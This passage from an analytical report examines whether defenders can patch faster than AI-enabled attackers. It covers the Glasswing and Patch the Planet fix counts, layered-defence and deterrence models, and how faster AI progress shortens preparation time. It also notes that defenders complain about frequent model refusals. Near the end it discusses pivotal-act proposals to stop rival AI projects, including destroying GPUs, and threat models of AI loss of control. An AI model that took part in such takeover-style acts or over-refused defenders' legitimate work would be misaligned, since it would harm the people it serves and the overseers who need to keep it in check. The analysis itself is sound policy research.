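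According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders in August, days after delaying its Astra model because of Astra's hacking abilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber was a more permissive version of an existing model. It spared defenders many refusals, a common complaint about leading models, but did not give them early access to Astra. More recently, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to defenders such as local governments, community banks and infrastructure operators.

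### How quickly did fixes follow?

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws, according to a copy of Anthropic's figures posted on the mailing-list site Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the date of Anthropic's newest count, they had patched 629 of 5,087.

Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings gives a much lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed and compared them with 37,966 total findings.

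OpenAI has a similar open-source project, Patch the Planet, in which security experts check each finding and prepare a patch before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI's undated page *Daybreak* gives the project's results.

| What is counted | Date in 2026 | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, serious open-source flaws reported | 22 May | 75 of 530 | 14% |
| Glasswing, all open-source flaws reported | 22 May | 97 of 1,596 | 6% |
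| Glasswing, all open-source flaws reported | 2 November | 629 of 5,087 | 12% |
| Glasswing, ledger fixes against all candidate flaws | 2 November | 217 of 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Patch the Planet, patches accepted against findings | undated | 458 of 1,885 | 24% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw. Some had probably released patches without a public notice, and Anthropic could easily miss those patches. Maintainers were also already overloaded, so the reports added to a backlog.

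The 90-day period no longer explains much of the shortfall in known patches, because it ended by 20 August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, only 39% of the flaws would have a known patch. Some of the rest must have been patched without an announcement, but nobody knows how many.

The two-week average that Anthropic gave for patching a serious flaw cannot cover all the reported flaws. If maintainers patched at a steady rate that took two weeks on average, and the typical report were only a week old, they would have fixed about 39% of the serious flaws by 22 May, but they had fixed only 14%. The average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which leaves out the slowest cases.

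These counts give a rough estimate of μ for open-source software. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 flaws, while the number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. An average of about 3,000 flaws were therefore waiting for a patch over those 0.45 years, which puts μ at about 0.4 a year. The more generous assumption that all 532 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May puts it at about 1 a year.

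Some reports also needed no patch. At maintainers' request, Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unchecked reports by May. If half of those were false alarms, the generous estimate rises to 1.9. The next table applies Commey's formula to these rates, using his 1.72-year window. One column assumes his baseline adversary, and the other an adversary who takes four months on average, roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3.

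| Deployment rate (μ) | What it represents | Chance against a 1.05-year adversary | Chance against a four-month adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | open-source patching, simple estimate | 27% | 12% |
| 1.0 | open-source patching, generous estimate | 49% | 25% |
| 1.9 | the same, allowing for false alarms | 66% | 39% |
| 2.5 | Commey's baseline | 72% | 45% |
| 12 | a company that needs a month on average (invented) | 93% | 80% |

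All three open-source estimates are below Commey's baseline, although unannounced patches could account for some of the gap. The estimates also leave out the time users take to install a patch, so machines become safe at an even lower rate.

Companies that control their own code have done much better. Mozilla, which handles almost every step itself, fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker model. Defenders can also get much of this speed without early access. By June, reviewers at organisations using OpenAI's code-scanning service, Codex Security, had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, though OpenAI does not say how serious those findings were.

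Patch the Planet suggests that open-source projects can move faster when they receive finished patches. Its experts produced 661 patches, and maintainers accepted 69% of them. The projects had volunteered, which probably made them more receptive than the average recipient of a Glasswing report, and accepted patches may still be waiting for the next release. Even so, sending a tested patch instead of a report spares overworked maintainers one of the steps they have least time for.

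### Disputed counts

VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of Glasswing. VulnCheck's Garrity found that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but marked only 15 more as fixed in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's conclusion that fixes have stalled and that the work of checking findings is shifting to the maintainers Glasswing was meant to help.

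Whether fixes have stalled depends on which of Anthropic's counts is used. Over the same two months, the number of patched flaws on its dashboard rose from 421 to 629. The ledger's figure of 217 is probably too low, because Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk. Garrity's own research also suggests an undercount, since he has traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic, and such entries often accompany a fix. Anthropic has not explained the gap between the two counts, so its higher figure is hard to check.

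Dividing 217 by 37,966 also makes the result look worse than it is, because the larger number counts candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that its models produce, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers cannot fix a flaw that Anthropic has not reported. But the unreported findings are also a problem, since a head start has no value until a finding is reported. In September, Garrity identified 18 flaws that were patched before Anthropic told the maintainer about them.

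VulnCheck's argument about the burden on maintainers is better supported. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 ledger entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Its count of reported flaws fell between October and November because many reports turned out to repeat earlier ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

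Garrity sees a conflict between results like these and Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. That figure covers only findings that outside security firms have checked, and it includes duplicates and genuine bugs that a maintainer will probably never fix. VulnCheck associates the curl reports with a new scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. If so, Stenberg's experience is weak evidence about the accuracy of reviewed findings, but it shows how much work unreviewed ones create. Anthropic has moved towards sending more unreviewed findings because its own reviewers could not keep up.

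Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. Some of the flaws may be of little use to attackers. But a successful defender-first window would also produce a low number, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would have used without that window.

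In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) made a broader complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it odd that almost nothing had been patched, suspected something "fishy" in the data and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, and it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding in the ledger so that outsiders can later confirm that it did not alter the details. This partly answers Schneier, but until Anthropic reveals a finding, outsiders cannot tell from its fingerprint whether it is serious, or even real.

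### Who should get access first?

Ee and Kraprayoon use "differential access" to mean any attempt to widen the gap between what defenders and attackers can do with AI. They helped coin the term in a 2025 report, which argued that developers think too much about how people might misuse a model and too little about which defenders could use it safely. The report proposed spreading low-risk abilities as widely as possible, limiting riskier ones to vetted users and reserving the most dangerous for a very few. A developer could still share the benefits of the most dangerous models by running security tests for other organisations, much as Anthropic now gives customers Mythos 5's findings without giving them access to the model.

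The report also proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations whose software many others depend on. Its examples included Apple and the Linux Foundation, which both later joined Glasswing. Choosing partners by their reach makes sense if fixing one widely used program protects millions of people. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people.

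The protection from early access also depends on how quickly the selected organisations work. If they are responsible for 30% of exposed systems and each has a 72% chance of finishing in time, early access protects about 22% of systems on average. Their customers also have to install the fixes, and those who are slow to do so will gain little unless someone helps them.

Ee and Kraprayoon therefore suggest a second criterion, how much damage an attack would do. They would put power, water, transport and communications first, and consider how long each service would take to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes may be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. Operators of these services often lack the staff to use a powerful model, so access alone would help them little.

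They compare an access restriction without such help to China's zero-Covid policy, which postponed many deaths instead of preventing them. In Commey's formula, μ is then close to zero, so a longer window delays the harm but hardly increases the number of defenders who are ready when the window ends.

The comparison with vaccination is limited because one vaccination campaign can protect people against severe illness for months, while each patch removes only one flaw. Cyber defenders therefore need the capacity to keep patching after the early-access window closes. Postponing harm is also valuable in itself, since hospitals can provide normal services during a year without attacks.

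Ee and Kraprayoon want a government programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. It would pay companies to turn general AI models into tools for hospitals and water utilities, test those tools on simulated copies of real equipment, and send engineers to help install them. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do this alone, because such customers are too few and too varied to attract security companies. One American agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals.

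Admitting more defenders also creates more ways for access to leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation has a 0.1% chance each month of letting an attacker use its account. The monthly chance of at least one leak is then 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. A developer can close a stolen account once it notices the misuse, so the damage is smaller than if someone stole the model itself. Giving defenders only the model's results reduces the risk further, but limits them to the tasks the developer offers.

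AI developers also have commercial reasons to restrict or open access to their models. Commey notes that restricted access protects a company's subscription income and its customers' dependence on it, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Open release can be just as self-interested if it helps a company set an industry standard while others bear the harm from misuse. Commey would therefore tie a defender-first window to results that outsiders can check, such as tested patches and the share of important systems that have them. If defenders missed these targets, the developer would have to review its plan before releasing the next model. It could extend its own window, but it could not stop a competitor from releasing a comparable model in the meantime.

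## Does speed decide the outcome?

The timing models treat an unpatched machine as compromised once attackers have a working exploit. In practice, attackers often fail against such machines or never target them, so the models overstate the danger of most late patching. But the reasons attackers fail or don't try either depend on the speed of some other defence or weaken as exploits become easier to produce.

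### Layers of defence

Few organisations rely on patches alone. An intruder who exploits an unpatched server may still have to get past a firewall, restricted permissions and software that watches for unusual behaviour. Suppose there are n such layers and an attempt gets past each with probability p. If the layers fail independently, the attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ, and the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

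chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) shows that a few more layers of defense can offset an exponential increase in attacks. In one example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach from five attempts to about 0.1%. Against a million attempts, 25 such layers give the same protection. Ten layers would also be enough if each failed only 13% of the time.

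A late patch then means one missing layer. With nine layers instead of ten, each attempt is 2.3 times as likely to succeed, but the chance of success is still only 0.05%.

This arithmetic depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Suppose one attempt in a thousand uses something that opens every layer at once, such as an administrator's password. The table shows the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds.

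| Layers | All layers independent | With the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 70% |
| 25 | less than one in a million | 63% |

Adding layers does almost nothing about a shared weakness, such as the one that let NotPetya through well-patched networks. Averages across organisations can mislead too. If layers fail 23% of the time in half of organisations and 63% in the other half, the average is still 43%, but ten layers let through 23 times as many attempts overall as they would if the failure rate were 43% everywhere.

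Some systems also have few layers. Lohn notes that a web service open to the internet may have only a filter and some checks on what users send. The argument is therefore weakest for the kind of server that the PaperCut and PHP attackers targeted. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments for each side. One favouring defenders is that attackers must penetrate all defences, and one favouring attackers is that they need only one success. Both can be true, because an attacker has to beat every layer of a given target but only one of many targets.

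Attackers who learn are a greater problem. If every layer they break stays broken, they fail on average only n × (1 − p)/p times before getting through n layers that each fail with probability p. For ten layers that fail 43% of the time, that is about 13 failures, compared with more than 4,000 for attackers who start afresh each time. The defender's main hope is then to detect them during those failed attempts.

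In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through unnoticed is below 5%, and doubling the detection rate cuts it to about one in a hundred million. But the calculation assumes that a defender who notices an attack repairs every layer the attacker has broken, including by patching software. An organisation that takes months to patch would not get this protection.

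Relative speed matters even more when layers are meant only to slow an intruder down. If defenders detect intruders at a rate λ and each layer takes a time τ to beat, an intruder gets past n layers undetected with probability e^(−λτn). With 15 layers and λτ equal to 1, that probability is about one in three million. If AI makes attackers ten times faster and detection stays the same, the probability rises to 22%. If both sides speed up equally, the chance per attempt stays the same, but attackers can make more attempts. Lohn points out that many steps in an attack are already hard to speed up, and that defenders can slow down other steps, for instance by locking accounts or requiring a person's approval.

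### Attackers use few of the available flaws

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that attackers take the cheapest reliable path to their goal. An attacker who wants to get into a company's build system may find it cheaper to buy a stolen password, deceive an employee or recruit an insider than to exploit a flaw. This would help explain why attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, down to 1.4% in the first half of 2026 by VulnCheck's count.

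Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports a similar pattern from Cisco's research unit Talos. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October 2026 release.

The danger to owners can grow even as the share of flaws that are exploited falls, because their risk depends on the number exploited. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to CISA's catalogue by 27 November, compared with 224 a year earlier. Recent flaws will also look safer than they are until evidence of attacks on them emerges. Pesoli and colleagues warn that public records miss many of the most valuable exploits, which attackers use quietly against a few targets.

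The evidence on how soon attackers exploit published flaws is mixed. VulnCheck found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to its figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports much faster exploitation, based on third-quarter data from the security company Rapid7. VulnCheck's median for the first half of the year was 80 days, so the two companies are probably counting different sets of flaws. If Rapid7's figure holds for the flaws that attackers care most about, few patches are urgent, but defenders need those few within days.

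Defenders can use this pattern only if they can tell which flaws attackers will choose. VulnCheck describes a CISA directive that uses warning signs to identify these flaws, such as evidence of exploitation or an attack that is easy to automate, and calls for repairs within as little as three days. This is a sensible way to use scarce staff, but if the warning sign is an attack, the repairs come too late for the first victims.

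Many intrusions do not begin with a software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches and through stolen credentials in 22%. In Mandiant's investigations, the figures were 33% and 16%. Patching would not have prevented the initial entry in most of these cases, though it may limit what an intruder does next, as with the Windows kernel flaws described earlier.

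Flaws have since become a more common way in. They were the entry point for 31% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Infosecurity Magazine. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute this less to AI than to organisations falling further behind on patching. If they are right, slow patching was already changing attackers' choices before the strongest models arrived.

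Cheap exploits would change those choices further. Suppose a criminal earns $20 from each machine. A $50,000 exploit then breaks even at 2,500 unpatched machines, and a $2,000 exploit at 100. If 100,000 machines need the patch and the number still unpatched halves every 30 days, the flaw is worth attacking for about 160 days at the higher price and 299 days at the lower one. At the lower price, programs with only a few hundred users also become worthwhile targets. These numbers are invented, apart from the $2,000, which is roughly what Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost.

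Some exploits are still expensive. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024, and they stress that such prices are for exclusive, reliable access to hardened devices. In an Anthropic experiment, about $4,000 of computing produced two crude browser exploits, but only with some security features removed. Reliable zero-days may therefore stay expensive while exploits for flaws with published fixes, the kind that late patching exposes people to, become cheap.

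A capable model also does not guarantee a successful attack. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) discusses a 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-backed group used Claude against about 30 organisations. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but most of the attacks failed, and the group relied on known tools that a well-equipped defender can detect. Maschmeyer forecasts that AI will favour defence, but this depends on faster patching, and he accepts that attackers may win without it.

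### Can fast repair deter attackers?

Some attackers may not try if they expect defenders to react quickly. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study a defender who decides how much to spend on finding and repairing flaws, and an attacker who sees this decision before choosing how hard to search for flaws. They focus on AI systems, such as an assistant that a malicious document can mislead, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary software.

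An attacker profits only by finding a flaw before the defender does, and then only until the defender repairs the breach. Faster discovery makes it harder for the attacker to get there first, and faster repair shortens the time in which a break-in pays. The attacker gives up searching when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value × productivity / cost

Both rates on the left are the defender's. On the right, value is what the attacker earns per day from a working exploit, productivity is how quickly flaws are found per unit of effort, and cost is the price of that unit.

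In the paper's illustrative baseline, the right-hand side is 4 and both of the defender's rates are 1, so the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling the repair rate alone reduces that to 29%. Doubling both rates makes searching unprofitable, so the attacker stops. The earlier harm sum excludes this benefit because it holds the number of attackers fixed.

AI makes deterrence harder by lowering the attacker's costs. If searching becomes ten times cheaper, the product of the defender's two rates has to be ten times higher to maintain deterrence. When Majumdar and Chavan cut the attack cost to an eighth of its baseline, deterrence costs the defender more than it is worth. The defender then does best by putting all extra spending into repair, which makes it 2.4 times as fast. The attacker still succeeds 73% of the time, but keeps access for less than half as long as before.

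Deterrence also works poorly when one exploit works against many organisations. If a thousand equally valuable firms run the same program and one of them repairs breaches ten times faster, the attacker's income falls by less than 0.1%. Most of the firms would have to speed up their repairs before the attacker lost interest.

Majumdar and Chavan assume that the attacker's spending leaves the defender's tools as good as before. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, drops that assumption. In this model, attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to weaken the defender's AI, for instance by learning to evade a detector or by flooding analysts with alarms. The odds of a breach are

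odds = baseline odds × attack strength / (1 + defensive AI × effectiveness)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline chance of a breach is 20% and the defender's AI has an effectiveness of 4, which divides the odds of a breach by 1 + 4. The chance falls to just under 5%. If attackers' AI doubles the strength of attacks, the odds double and the chance rises to 9%. If that AI also halves the effectiveness of the defence, the odds are divided by only 1 + 2, and the chance rises to 14%.

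The more defensive AI an organisation has deployed, the more an attacker gains by undermining it. A moderate investment can therefore provoke more effort from attackers instead of deterring them. Majumdar and Chavan similarly find that an attacker at first searches harder to keep up as the defender gets better at finding flaws. Bono also argues, outside the formal model, that one firm's defences may send attackers to another firm, and that a state pursuing a valuable target may switch to simpler methods instead of giving up.

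Bono's result on late investment is the most directly relevant to timing. Under the model's main conditions, the contest between attacker and defender settles at the same level of security no matter when the defender starts investing, but a late start leads to more breaches along the way. The result requires that attackers' AI does not wear down defences too quickly, because otherwise there may be more than one possible end point. It also depends on the organisation surviving its early losses.

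### More investment on both sides

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) expect that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth will favour attack at first and defence later, in conflicts ranging from ground invasions to the search for software flaws. For example, when two small armies face each other across a long border, the defender leaves gaps, and if both armies grow somewhat, the invader can push more troops through one of them. If they keep growing, the defender eventually has enough troops to hold the whole border and close the gaps.

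For software, suppose a program has N flaws and each side finds x of them at random. The attacker gains a zero-day for every flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number is

zero-days = x × (1 − x/N)

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. The number of usable flaws peaks when each side has found half of all flaws, and it reaches zero when the defender has found them all. The defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might if they use similar AI tools. Talos appears to expect something like this when it predicts that the surge in new flaws will level off once AI has worked through old code.

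This claim is about the amount of effort, not its timing. Defenders could reach the favourable end of the curve after one year or after twenty, with very different losses before then. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general model has a single round and cannot show coverage changing over time. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although machines remain exposed until their owners install a patch.

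If the formula includes coverage c, the share of machines that have each available patch, the average machine has x × (1 − c × x/N) flaws that the attacker can find and the owner has not patched. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Full coverage | 70% coverage | 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 33 | 40 |
| 90 | 9 | 33 | 58 |
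| 100 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

With 70% patch coverage, further investment eventually helps the defender, but only slightly. With coverage below 50%, further investment helps the attacker at every level. A defender who finds every flaw therefore reaches the favourable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve only if the patches are installed on enough machines.

### Where speed matters most

Target selection and deterrence do little to limit self-spreading attacks. A worm can try every machine it reaches with almost no extra effort, so the owner of an unimportant computer cannot count on being ignored. Defenders also have to reach the coverage threshold before the worm is released, because they may have only hours afterwards.

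Identical software has a similar effect, since one exploit works on every copy. If ten hospitals in a region use ten different records systems, a new exploit closes one hospital, and the others can take its patients. If all ten use the same system, they may close on the same day. The total number of closures over many years could be the same in both cases, but the shared system makes each late patch far more dangerous.

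Bono's result that a late defender ends up as secure as an early one is not reassuring when harm is irreversible, because a patch cannot undo the theft of medical records or the interception of messages.

Slow recovery makes every break-in more damaging. If late patching leads to ten extra break-ins, an operator that restores service in four hours each time loses 40 hours of service, while one that needs ten days loses 2,400. An operator that cannot patch faster can still reduce this loss by keeping tested backups and practising restoring from them, which also helps against intruders who use a stolen password.

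## What changes if AI progress speeds up?

The timing models so far have treated the pace of AI progress as fixed. If progress speeds up, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, but only some of the defenders' delays get shorter. Software defences can mostly keep up, but those that need factories, clinical trials or public consent may not, unless people deploy them in advance.

### Which delays get shorter

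AI can shorten L, the time a defence takes to produce, because people do much of that work on computers. It can also shorten the half-life where software installs itself. Suppose a browser fix takes 14 days to produce and has a half-life of 5 days, so 95% of machines have it by day 36. If both steps become ten times faster, that date moves to day 4. For servers that people patch by hand, with a half-life of 30 days, producing the fix ten times faster only moves the date from day 144 to day 131.

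Many delays in deploying defenses have little to do with computers. Bernardi and colleagues divide society's adaptation to AI into identifying a risk, choosing a response and carrying it out. Better models can help a lot with the first two, but the third also depends on public understanding, on institutions with enough money and staff, and sometimes on agreement between countries. For example, society took decades to act against smoking even after the harm was widely known. As *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out, defensive AI also has to stay within the law, while hostile AI does not. A defender's agent may not break into a stranger's server to patch it without permission, even if an attacker's agent is about to break in.

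Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks sufficiently advanced AI would speed up physical installation too. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) addresses a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and, in one ending, kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters, lamps and sensors by then. The objection is fair, because the scenario gives one side enormous industrial power and leaves everyone else roughly where they are today. But AI will probably be able to design things long before it can build them on that scale, and until then defenders would still be slow to install what they can quickly design.

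### What a six-month lead is worth

Faster progress makes a fixed time lead more valuable. Suppose open-weight models stay six months behind the frontier, and the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. Defenders with the best model could handle tasks 2.4 times as long as attackers with open-weight models could. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would let defenders handle tasks eight times as long. The larger gap helps defenders wherever a stronger model can directly defeat a weaker one, for instance by finding every flaw that the weaker one could find.

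But defenders also get less time. Under the table's assumptions, defenders see a dangerous capability coming when it is three doublings away, attackers get it six months after it first appears at the frontier, and a new threat of this kind appears every three doublings.

| Doubling time | Defenders' advantage in task length | Warning before attackers have the capability | Time between threats |
|---|---|---|---|
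| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 20 months | 14 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 9 months | 3 months |

If preparing for each threat takes a year, defenders in the first row can finish one programme before they need to start the next. In the last row they have to run four at once, and each finishes three months late. A model that is 64 times better may shorten the research, but a water utility still has the same few engineers to install the results of all four programmes.

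The lag may not stay fixed, either. If the followers speed up as much as the leader, a two-month doubling time shrinks the lag to about two and a half months. The defenders' advantage then stays at 2.4 times, but their warning time falls to eight and a half months. AISI found shorter lags in 2026, which makes this a real possibility.

Toner expects newer models to hold off older ones only in some cases. She worries more about several new threats arriving within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a possible loss of control over AI. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

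### How long the Covid-19 vaccines took

Faster design would have done little to speed up the Covid-19 vaccines, because designing them already took very little time. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. Trials in people began in March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence came out. If that vaccine was designed as quickly as Moderna's, instant design would have saved two of those days.

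Distribution then took longer than development in much of the world. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first dose outside a trial to 8 December 2020. The approximate dates in the table are based on counts collected by Our World in Data.

| Population | Half had a first dose by | Time since 8 December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | late February 2021 | under 3 months |
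| United Kingdom | late April 2021 | 4½ months |
| United States | late May 2021 | 5½ months |
| World | early November 2021 | 11 months |
| Low-income countries | not reached; about a quarter by the end of 2022 | – |

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccine doses, aimed for 20% coverage by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization aimed for 40%. Watson and colleagues attribute the failure to meet these targets to a vaccine shortage. Even so, they estimate, based on officially reported deaths, that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year.

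Brazil could have prevented many more COVID-19 deaths by starting vaccination earlier. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* estimates that vaccination saved more than 58,000 people over 60 in the first seven months, and that an earlier start could have saved another 47,000. Rio de Janeiro was vaccinating about 0.4% of its people each day, a pace at which reaching half the population takes 125 days. According to *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, starting ten days earlier and vaccinating 25% faster could have prevented about 15,000 deaths there. Starting 30 days earlier, apparently at the same faster pace, could have prevented about 32,000, or 45% of the deaths after vaccination began.

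Speed mattered less in Australia, where most people were vaccinated before the largest wave. *Assessing the impact of Australia's mass vaccination campaigns* estimates that full coverage by the end of July 2021 would have removed almost the whole peak in deaths from the Delta variant, but only 13% of deaths over the whole period. By November, more than 92% of people over 50 in New South Wales were fully vaccinated, so an earlier campaign would have changed little when Omicron arrived. Immunity also fades, which the coverage formula does not account for.

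### The 100 Days Mission

Governments, companies and health organisations have since tried to shorten L. The 100 Days Mission, launched in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines developed, approved and ready for large-scale production within 100 days of someone identifying a pandemic threat. If the Covid-19 vaccines had met that target and then spread at the same pace, half of Britain would have had a first dose by about day 243 instead of day 469, and half the world by about day 440 instead of day 660. The real gain would have been smaller, because manufacturers used the months of trials to build up production.

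In January 2026 the target was still out of reach in many areas, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). The Secretariat's full *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) describes AI tools that help choose vaccine targets and find new uses for existing drugs. Faster design does little about the remaining problems. Test developers struggle to get virus samples, have to satisfy different regulators and cannot count on enough factories. Research funding fell in the 2024 financial year, and in 2025 the United States closed a programme for better Covid-19 vaccines and a network of antiviral research centres. Few people have tested the systems that would trigger an emergency response.

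### Defences already in place

People can avoid most of these delays by installing a defence before they know which disease it will have to stop. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment. Someone still has to distribute stockpiled masks and replace them as they age, and people have to be willing to wear them. The United States used much of its national stock of respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, did not fully replace them, and ran short in 2020.

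Ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps require less effort from the people they protect. They also work against any disease that spreads mainly through indoor air, including new ones. Buterin guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of four, telling infected people within hours that they should isolate by a factor of three, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles. The figures are rough, and multiplying them assumes that everyone has all three defences and that their effects don't overlap.

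The worm threshold can also be used to estimate how many buildings would need cleaner air to stop an airborne disease. Suppose cleaner air prevents three quarters of infections wherever it is installed, and a share c of the places where people infect each other have it. Each infected person then infects R × (1 − 0.75 × c) others, where R is the number they would infect without cleaner air. If R is 2, 67% coverage stops the spread. If R is 3, it takes 89%, and if R is above 4, even full coverage is not enough without other measures. If half of the remaining places got cleaner air every five years, reaching 89% would take about 16 years. The work would therefore have to start before any warning of an outbreak, though even partial coverage slows an outbreak and gives vaccine makers more time.

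*d/acc* (2025), an earlier essay by Buterin, describes an imagined pandemic in 2042 in which people already carry pocket air testers. A day after scientists identify the new virus, a software update lets the testers detect it. Distributing the hardware is the slow part, and it was done years before, so faster AI shortens the work that remains. Many physical defences could work this way, including vaccine factories that can switch products, if somebody pays for them while there is no emergency.

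### Is gradual defence too slow?

Some people who fear losing control of AI think none of this will be ready in time. They argue for a **pivotal act**, a decisive step by one actor that ends the period of greatest danger. Others favour a **pivotal process**, in which many actors contribute to reaching safety.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argues that the first actor able to build an AI capable of destroying the world must prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He expects five other actors to have the same ability two years later. He argues that if the leading companies all hold back, they only delay this, because chips and training methods keep improving. He also thinks a company can't solve the problem by building only weak, safe systems, since another will build a stronger one.

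His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it to indicate how much power such an act would take. He thinks no weak act would be enough, because an AI that can stop every other project is too powerful to be harmless. He also argues that nobody could learn from a failure, since it would leave no survivors.

In the deadline formula's terms, Yudkowsky requires 100% coverage, which a defence with a half-life approaches but never reaches. If six actors each have an independent 90% chance of handling such an AI safely, the chance that all six do is 53%. His argument is strong if one failure is fatal, but weaker if secure software, clean air and other defences give people a good chance of surviving a hostile AI, because partial coverage is then worth having. The disagreement is largely about how powerful the first dangerous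 AI would be compared with everything else at the time.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, shares much of Yudkowsky's fear but not his conclusion. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he argues that a company does harm merely by planning to shut down its rivals. The rivals become afraid and race harder. The company has to hire people willing to attack others' property, and those people may come to distrust each other. If the company gets a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them, and that pressure will make it harder to judge an irreversible decision well.

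Critch also thinks the argument overlooks that, well before a company has an AI that could disable its competitors, it will have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He supports developing an emergency way to shut down hardware running an out-of-control AI, but doesn't want AI companies to plan it. One reader replied that people who favour a pivotal act doubt that anyone can persuade the outsiders. The cryptography findings of 2026 are modest evidence for Critch's view, since the NSA urged a switch to newer standards after the companies briefed the US government.

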